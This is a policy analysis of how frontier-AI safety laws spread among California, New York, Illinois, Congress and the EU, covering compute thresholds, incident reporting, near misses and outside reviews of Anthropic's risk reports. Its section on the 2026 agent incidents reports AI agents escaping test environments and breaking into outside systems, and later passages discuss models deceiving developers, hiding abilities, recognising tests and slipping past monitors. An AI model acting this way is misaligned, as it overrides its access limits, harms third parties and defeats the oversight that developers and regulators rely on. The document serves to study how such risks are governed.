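The New York legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The same two figures had appeared in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, so New York's legislators probably borrowed them from that bill.

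New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment that replaced much of its text with text from California's law. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also cut the maximum fines, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, and that closer alignment with California could help companies comply in several states.

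| Element | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| Dangerous conduct by the model | Expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Same list | Same list |
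| Artificial intelligence | Definition close to the OECD's | Same definition | Definition from an earlier Illinois law |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |

The New York law contains an error that seems to come from copying. California exempts the risk assessments that companies must submit under section 22757.12 from its public-records law. New York's version of the exemption cites section 1421, the counterpart of that section, but New York's drafters had moved the duty to submit the assessments to section 1422. Starke treats this kind of error as the best evidence of copying.

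Illinois combined California's and New York's laws. It took its definitions from California's, and the 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement that large developers must file and the contents of the state's annual report from New York's. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as modelled on those of the other two states. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799*, an earlier proposal, was even closer to California's act. It had the same title and turned CalCompute, a planned public computing service, into "ILCompute".

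The legislators had another model to choose from. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, much as New York's original bill had. The Illinois law is a copy with a substantial addition, a requirement for annual audits that goes beyond both states' rules. Didech had proposed audits in a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, and later became the chief House sponsor of SB 315.

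The EU's rules overlap with the state laws in subject but not in wording. Of the code's four dangers, all but manipulation appear in some form in the state definitions. The states' definition of a cyberattack covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so that clause would not apply if a criminal directed a model through each step of an attack on a power grid.

### Why the thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

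The operations in these laws are the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the others. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the figure is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above them all.

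The higher figure dates from October 2023, when President Joe Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ that December. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the EU's threshold covered the strongest models of the day and the American one only their successors. No experiment had shown that danger begins at either figure, and SB 53's legislative findings include no reason for choosing 10²⁶.

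Such a threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. If the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold a year, they will pass a threshold set at ten times the current maximum in about 20 months. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a dangerous model could stay below the American threshold. California's legislators foresaw part of this problem, warning in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

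The best argument for a computing threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training a model, but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether companies can tell early if the law covers them, whether outsiders can check this, and what thresholds federal law and international standards use. The review gives California a regular opportunity to learn, but also a reason to converge on whatever figure others have chosen.

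South Korea chose 10²⁶ even though it borrowed so much else from the EU. Its officials may have followed the American figure or wanted to spare Korean developers, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Korea's ministry drafted its decree and before any of the three states had a law. The threshold remained in use after the policy that introduced it ended, which suggests that legislators were using a convenient shared number.

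### Company policies as a source of law

The idea of a published safety framework came from companies. Anthropic released its first one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

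California's legislators acknowledged this origin in their findings, which call voluntary frameworks "an industry best practice" but add that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. New York's findings repeat the passage with small changes. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus on publishing safety frameworks is emerging across state and international rules.

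The states did not copy the strictest of the Seoul promises. SB 53 requires a company to review its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model, but does not forbid it to deploy a dangerous one. Under SB 53, a company has to stop only if its own framework says it will.

Companies that already had frameworks had little to lose from such a law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. This resembles the chain Siegmann and Anderljung describe, in which a company that already bears a cost favours imposing it on rivals. Anthropic may also have supported the bill for the safety reasons it gives.

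By October 2026, Anthropic had drafted a federal bill with language that mirrors SB 53, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). SB 53 uses these figures to define which risks a company has to study, but in the draft they would limit when the government may block a model, and so determine which risks it has to tolerate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

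### What evidence state legislators used

California is the best-documented case of legislators looking for evidence before regulating. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this led to an expert working group, whose report recommended protecting whistleblowers and aligning rules with leading safety practices. SB 53's findings say that the report and legislative testimony reflect advances in AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks.

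The findings do not name any particular model evaluation or incident. They also do not name the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, first published in January 2025. There may be an indirect link to that report, since the findings divide catastrophic risks into "malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the report's three categories.

New York's legislators repeated California's conclusions but left out some of the grounds for them. In its findings, California warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's version of the same sentence mentions only "catastrophic risks". It also omits California's citation of the expert report. New York's legislators may well have known the evidence, but they adopted California's wording without it.

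Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in Illinois, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New evidence of danger had appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, most visibly within the Trump administration. Edly-Allen filed the new text of SB 315 on 11 May, and before the end of the month the Senate had passed it by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Mythos may help explain this speed, but it does not explain the original idea, because HB4799 was already before the House in February.

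None of this was learning from results, because SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when Illinois voted, and California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models escape a test and reach RubyGems, a software service | May | Not reported to the EU as the AI Act required |
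| OpenAI agents take over a German website | May | Press reports, 4 September |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | Australia's government told in September |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | July | Summer |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | Not stated | Google's announcement, 18 September |

Neither the first two entries in the middle column nor the Medicare breach could have influenced the Illinois law, SB 315, although the two entries fall in the month of the Illinois votes and the breach came before the governor signed the bill on 6 July. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives learned of the German incident only weeks before it became public. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU was not notified about RubyGems.

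The state laws might not have brought these incidents to light either. They generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a health portal without hurting anyone would probably not qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from before July, did not require actual harm.

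Information Age reported in November 2026 that the breach had prompted plans for tougher rules in Australia. The US Congress was slower. Irwin found it occupied with other matters in early September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that later that month senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposing parties, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

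*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major federal proposals that existed by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
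| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before any release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The changes since summer are the best evidence that legislators were learning about risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November version instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.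 That version followed new evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Similarly, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties without anyone intending it, as happened to Hugging Face.

The incidents were probably (around 85%) a major reason for the stronger proposals. The main rival explanation is party politics, since the newest proposals come largely from Democrats, who take control of Congress in January. But Guthrie and Hawley are Republicans, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Nobody knows yet whether Congress will pass any of the proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

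### Whether EU law reaches tests inside a laboratory

The European Commission responded to the incidents under existing law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

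The companies may be able to dispute that the law applies. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry thinks this exclusion applies here, and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

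The text of the Act gives each side some support. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental break-in would hardly qualify. The Commission's better argument is Article 52, which requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A developer can learn this during training, so at least one duty must begin before release. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks also apply from the start of the main training run.

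Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel traces the difficulty to the Act's origins in product law, which is built around placing products on the market. Unlike a heater, an AI model can do much damage before it is sold, for example by breaking into another company's systems while its developer is still testing it. The American state laws avoid much of this problem. They define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's own development and use of a model, and they require frameworks to cover models that get around oversight inside the company.

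Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal cases that month, though they might be delayed until January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the Commission succeeds, it will have extended the law's reach in response to a danger without amending the law.

### How this spread differs from that of risk tiers

| Test | Evidence | What it favours |
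|---|---|---|
| Timing | State laws followed reports of growing capabilities but came before the 2026 incidents were known; the stronger federal proposals came after | Learning about risk |
| Source | An expert report in California; company frameworks; other states' laws | Learning about risk in California, imitation in New York and Illinois |
| Text | Near-identical definitions in three states; a misplaced reference in New York; new federal duties that match the incidents | Imitation among states, learning about risk in Congress |
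| Exposure | No known trade condition; the same few developers operate in all three states | Shared exposure to the risk, and a business interest in uniform rules |
| Reversal | The 10²⁶ threshold survived the end of Biden's order; the FRONTIER Act dropped its override of state laws after the incidents | Imitation for the number, learning about risk for the federal bills |

States kept passing these laws despite federal pressure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within weeks of Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and Illinois followed with stricter duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else. This is an American counterpart to the Brussels effect, and companies that want one set of rules have a reason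 to support that standard.

Evidence of danger was probably (around 70%) the main reason California acted. Imitation almost certainly explains most of the wording of the New York and Illinois laws, but it explains less well why those states wanted a law, since both could see the same advances in AI. A legislature that copies a definition from a state that consulted experts also benefits from some of what those experts learned, even if it never reads their report.

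Risk tiers spread to countries with few AI developers, such as Vietnam and Colombia, and kept their basic form while there was still little evidence about them. Frontier-model laws, by contrast, have spread mainly among governments with leading developers or a large market for their products. Vietnam considered the EU's concept of systemic risk but dropped it. Frontier rules also apply to a handful of companies whose tests and failures can become public within months. This has given legislators new evidence, and those in Congress have started to respond to it.

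## What each explanation implies for catastrophic risks

Whether a rule spread through learning or imitation matters for catastrophic risk only if the rule addresses that risk. A government could study deepfakes carefully, write an excellent labelling law and still do nothing about biological weapons.

### Which rules address which dangers

The table compares how four kinds of rule would address four dangers. "Use-based tiers" are the risk tiers used by the EU, Vietnam and others, and "model-based duties" are the rules for frontier models. No study has tested the rules against these dangers, so the entries are based on analysis of what each rule would do if companies obeyed it.

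| Danger | Labelling | Use-based tiers | Human oversight | Model-based duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Nothing: the user knows the advice comes from AI | Very little: no provider sells a system for this use | Very little: the person in control may be the attacker | Tests for dangerous knowledge, safeguards, protection against theft |
| Large cyberattacks | Very little: attackers can remove marks | Some protection for AI used in power grids and similar targets | Some: the target's staff can shut down a compromised AI system | Tests of hacking ability, safeguards, incident reports |
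| Loss of control | Very little: a label does not restrain a model | Little: the tier depends on the use, not the model's abilities | Some, if people notice in time and can still stop the model | Tests and safeguards for models that deceive or evade control |
| Harm from models used only inside a laboratory | Nothing: the duty covers content and chatbots that reach the public | Usually nothing: the EU exempts research before release | Usually nothing: the duty applies to high-risk uses | Some: American state laws cover internal use, but lawyers dispute the reach of EU law |

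Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. A label would tell them only that the answer came from AI. The chatbot's risk tier depends on the uses its provider intends, which never include weapons. A model-based duty is the only one of the four that would require the developer to find out beforehand whether the model can give useful help, and to block it from doing so.

The three rules that have spread most widely therefore do the least about these dangers. Human oversight comes closest to addressing them, but experiments on human reviewers give little reason to rely on it against a model that hides its errors.

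Model-based duties do not guarantee safety either. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A law can require a company to have filters and describe them in a published framework, but someone still has to check that the filters are on.

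Models used inside a laboratory are the hardest to regulate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with frontier laws has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a state law that covers internal use may still let a company decide how much to promise.

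Outsiders have looked inside AI laboratories mainly because companies let them. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside a company would escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Why quiet years teach so little

Shipan and Volden expect policies based on learning to turn out well, because governments adopt what has worked elsewhere. This expectation is reasonable for smoking bans, because governments can see their effect on restaurant revenue within a year or two. But it is hard to learn which rules prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes usually don't happen even without the rules.

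Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is either 1% or 0.1% a year, independently each year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) in the first case and about 99% (0.999¹⁰) in the second.

| Yearly risk | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

An official who starts out thinking the two risks equally likely, and then sees ten quiet years, should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 48%. It would take about 325 quiet years to become 95% sure that the risk is the lower one. A law that cut the danger tenfold would therefore look almost the same as a law that did nothing after a decade.

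A single catastrophe would be far more informative, raising the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 91%. But a government that waits for this evidence will act too late to prevent that catastrophe.

Having more countries with the same law adds little evidence about whether it prevents catastrophes. When 675 cities regulate smoking, each city's restaurants provide a separate result. But a handful of companies build the frontier models that everyone uses, and one escaped model could harm all countries at once, so 20 countries without a catastrophe are closer to one observation than to 20. The models also change every few months, so ten years without a catastrophe with old models are even weaker evidence about the next year.

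### Near misses as evidence

Other industries with rare disasters get around this problem by studying near misses, events that could have caused a disaster but did not. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA keep databases of accidents and the lesser incidents that precede them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) credits these records with helping regulators make decisions and develop safety procedures.

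Near misses help because they are more common than catastrophes. To continue the example, suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe. A yearly catastrophe risk of 1% then means about one near miss a year, and a risk of 0.1% means about one every ten years. The chance of going ten years without a near miss would be 37% at the lower risk but only 0.005% at the higher one. An official could therefore tell the two risk levels apart within a decade, without a catastrophe.

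This works only if someone notices the near misses. If companies detected only one in ten, the chance of a decade with no reports would be 90% at the lower risk and 37% at the higher one, so the lack of reports would again be weak evidence of low risk. The ratio of near misses to catastrophes is also a guess for AI, whereas aviation has decades of data.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how easily a company can miss one. In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the scan had missed. Staff came across this near miss in August, seven months after it happened, while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR. The company then searched about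 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

Automatic monitoring alone would leave gaps too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper also finds that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers harm that has already occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property, and the American state laws also leave out most near misses.

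Few governments have the means to collect such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by Chinese and British researchers, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What regulators can borrow from aviation and nuclear power

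A company that reports its own near miss gives regulators a reason to punish it. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to bring two aviation principles into the EU's AI rules: separating reports from liability, and having independent bodies investigate. When operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. US aviation divides these roles, with the FAA regulating airlines and a separate board investigating crashes.

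This conflicts with proposals to make developers liable for what their models do. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent break-ins, but also to keep quiet about them. One compromise is to hold the company liable for the damage but, if it reports a break-in promptly, to bar that report from being used as evidence against it.

Nuclear regulators face even rarer disasters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to adopt affirmative safety, which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds, instead of requiring regulators to prove that a model is dangerous.

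Nuclear engineers can attempt such a demonstration because they break an accident down into smaller failures they can measure. If a pump fails once in 100 demands and its backup also fails once in 100, both fail together once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model's filter and the monitor behind it. But if one trick gets past both, they fail together once in 100 rather than once in 10,000. Unlike a pump, a capable model or a person misusing it may look for such a trick.

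Tests before release provide another kind of evidence. A developer can check whether a model is able to plan an attack before anyone attempts one. The World Internet Conference recommends such tests for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, along with capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. The researchers admit that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood, so nobody can be sure the tests check for the right thing.

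A government can therefore learn about risk before a catastrophe. For example, it can learn that models break out of test environments and respond to that, as some members of Congress did in 2026. But before a catastrophe, it mostly can't learn whether its response has made one less likely.

### When copying makes sense

Imitation is a weak defense against catastrophic risks because a copied rule keeps the aims and gaps of the original. Countries that copied the EU's risk tiers adopted a system designed around uses such as hiring and lending. Copying also spreads omissions among laws that do aim at catastrophes. New York's final law replaced the state's own definition of a reportable incident with California's, as Sidhu and colleagues note, so neither state requires reports of most break-ins that hurt nobody.

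There is still a good case for copying a rule whose effect is uncertain. In an invented example, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and a foreign rule has a 30% chance of halving it and a 70% chance of doing nothing. If the rule works, the risk over ten years falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. Given the chance that it fails, the expected reduction is about 1.4 percentage points. A rule that costs €1 billion over the decade is then worth adopting if a catastrophe would cost more than about €71 billion. The government does not need proof that the rule works, which could take centuries to get.

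That argument supports copying a rule only if the rule has a real chance of reducing the danger. For a labelling rule and the danger of biological weapons, the 30% in the example would be close to zero, and no catastrophe would be large enough to justify the cost on those grounds. A government that believes a general law has dealt with AI may also be slower to pass the law it needs.

Crum adds that AI brings fundamental uncertainty rather than a few well-specified risks, so selective copying is a sensible first step if governments then monitor the results. Most countries in the World Internet Conference's study lack the reporting arrangements needed for that monitoring.

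A law copied for its prestige may still create an agency, train its staff and give companies somewhere to send reports. In 2026, the EU's AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents because lawmakers had given it powers two years earlier, before anyone knew of such incidents. Vietnam's law, whose tiers are probably copied, provides for an incident portal that officials could later extend to cover near misses. Brazil and Colombia could end up with agencies that exist only on paper, which would not bring these benefits.

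Shared definitions are especially useful for rare events. Sidhu and colleagues point out that inconsistent definitions make incidents hard to compare. If ten countries each receive two reports a year and count them in the same way, researchers have 20 comparable cases instead of ten separate lists of two. However, countries with identical rules cannot find out which rule works better. For catastrophic risks, it would make sense to copy the reporting form exactly and allow more variation in the safeguards.

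### How far trade leverage reaches

Trade leverage can bind many companies faster than persuasion. Shipan and Volden describe a domestic parallel in which the US government made states lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. They consider coerced policies unlikely to be the best ones, because the government applying the pressure decides the content.

The same kind of power can remove rules. Shipan and Volden describe how the tobacco industry fought strict city smoking rules by pressing for state laws that barred cities from having their own. American trade agreements already limit one tool that an AI regulator might want. The source-code clause in Malaysia's agreement would prevent the country from routinely inspecting a frontier model's code before sale.

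Leverage over companies is more promising for catastrophic risks than for hiring software because only a few companies build frontier models. If the EU can change how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and test their models, it does not need to persuade 100 governments. All three companies want European customers, and a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover matters to them. Colombia or Vietnam would struggle to make a similar threat on its own.

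But the threat of losing a market works best on products that a company wants to sell there. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model it did not plan to release. Keeping that model out of Europe would cost the company nothing. The EU could still put the company's other sales at risk through fines, if the Commission wins the argument that the AI Act applies before release. A developer that has no European business and puts its model online for anyone to download would have less to lose.

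The United States has a more direct route. Several of the leading developers are American companies, so Congress could bind them by ordinary law, without any trade condition. For the most dangerous models, the policies of the governments of the few countries where developers are based probably matter more than the number of countries with an AI act.

### Why a rule's origin does not settle whether it works

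Why a legislature adopted a rule and how the rule affects AI laboratories are separate questions that need separate evidence. US states raised their drinking ages under financial pressure, yet most research credits the change with reducing road deaths among young people. Lawmakers could also choose a compute threshold after studying the best evidence available and still see better training methods make it obsolete.

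The cause matters more for whether governments later revise their rules. A government that acted on evidence of danger is the most likely to revise its rule when that evidence changes, which is the assumption behind the reversal test. Because models improve every few months, a government's willingness to revise a rule could matter as much as the rule's original quality.

### How hard it is to judge safeguards from the inside

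If a rule's origin cannot show whether it works, someone has to examine the safeguards it produces. METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most serious attempts to do so. They cover misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal. Another is that severe misalignment the company has not noticed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. Others are that monitoring and security would probably limit the damage if a model misbehaved. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February. One limitation it listed is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case good behaviour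 in a test would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

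A legislator who saw no catastrophe in 2026 might credit the safety frameworks that state laws require. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the better explanation is that the models were too weak to cause one, and their weakness will stop protecting us as they improve.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. It agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

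More access did not remove the difficulty. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers from August to October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot choose between them, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers speed up.

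This uncertainty makes the law harder to enforce. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If experts with inside access cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a Californian official with only a published summary has little chance of holding a company to its own framework.

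Cotra (2026), who works on risk investigations at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that rival developers can try each other's methods and independent scientists can check the evaluators.

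Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a real obstacle to this, and some details could also help attackers. Regulators could see such material in confidence, but other governments could then not learn from it. For now, a ministry in Hanoi or Bogotá that wanted to base its rules on how well frontier safeguards work would have to rely on the judgement of a few people who have seen evidence they cannot share.
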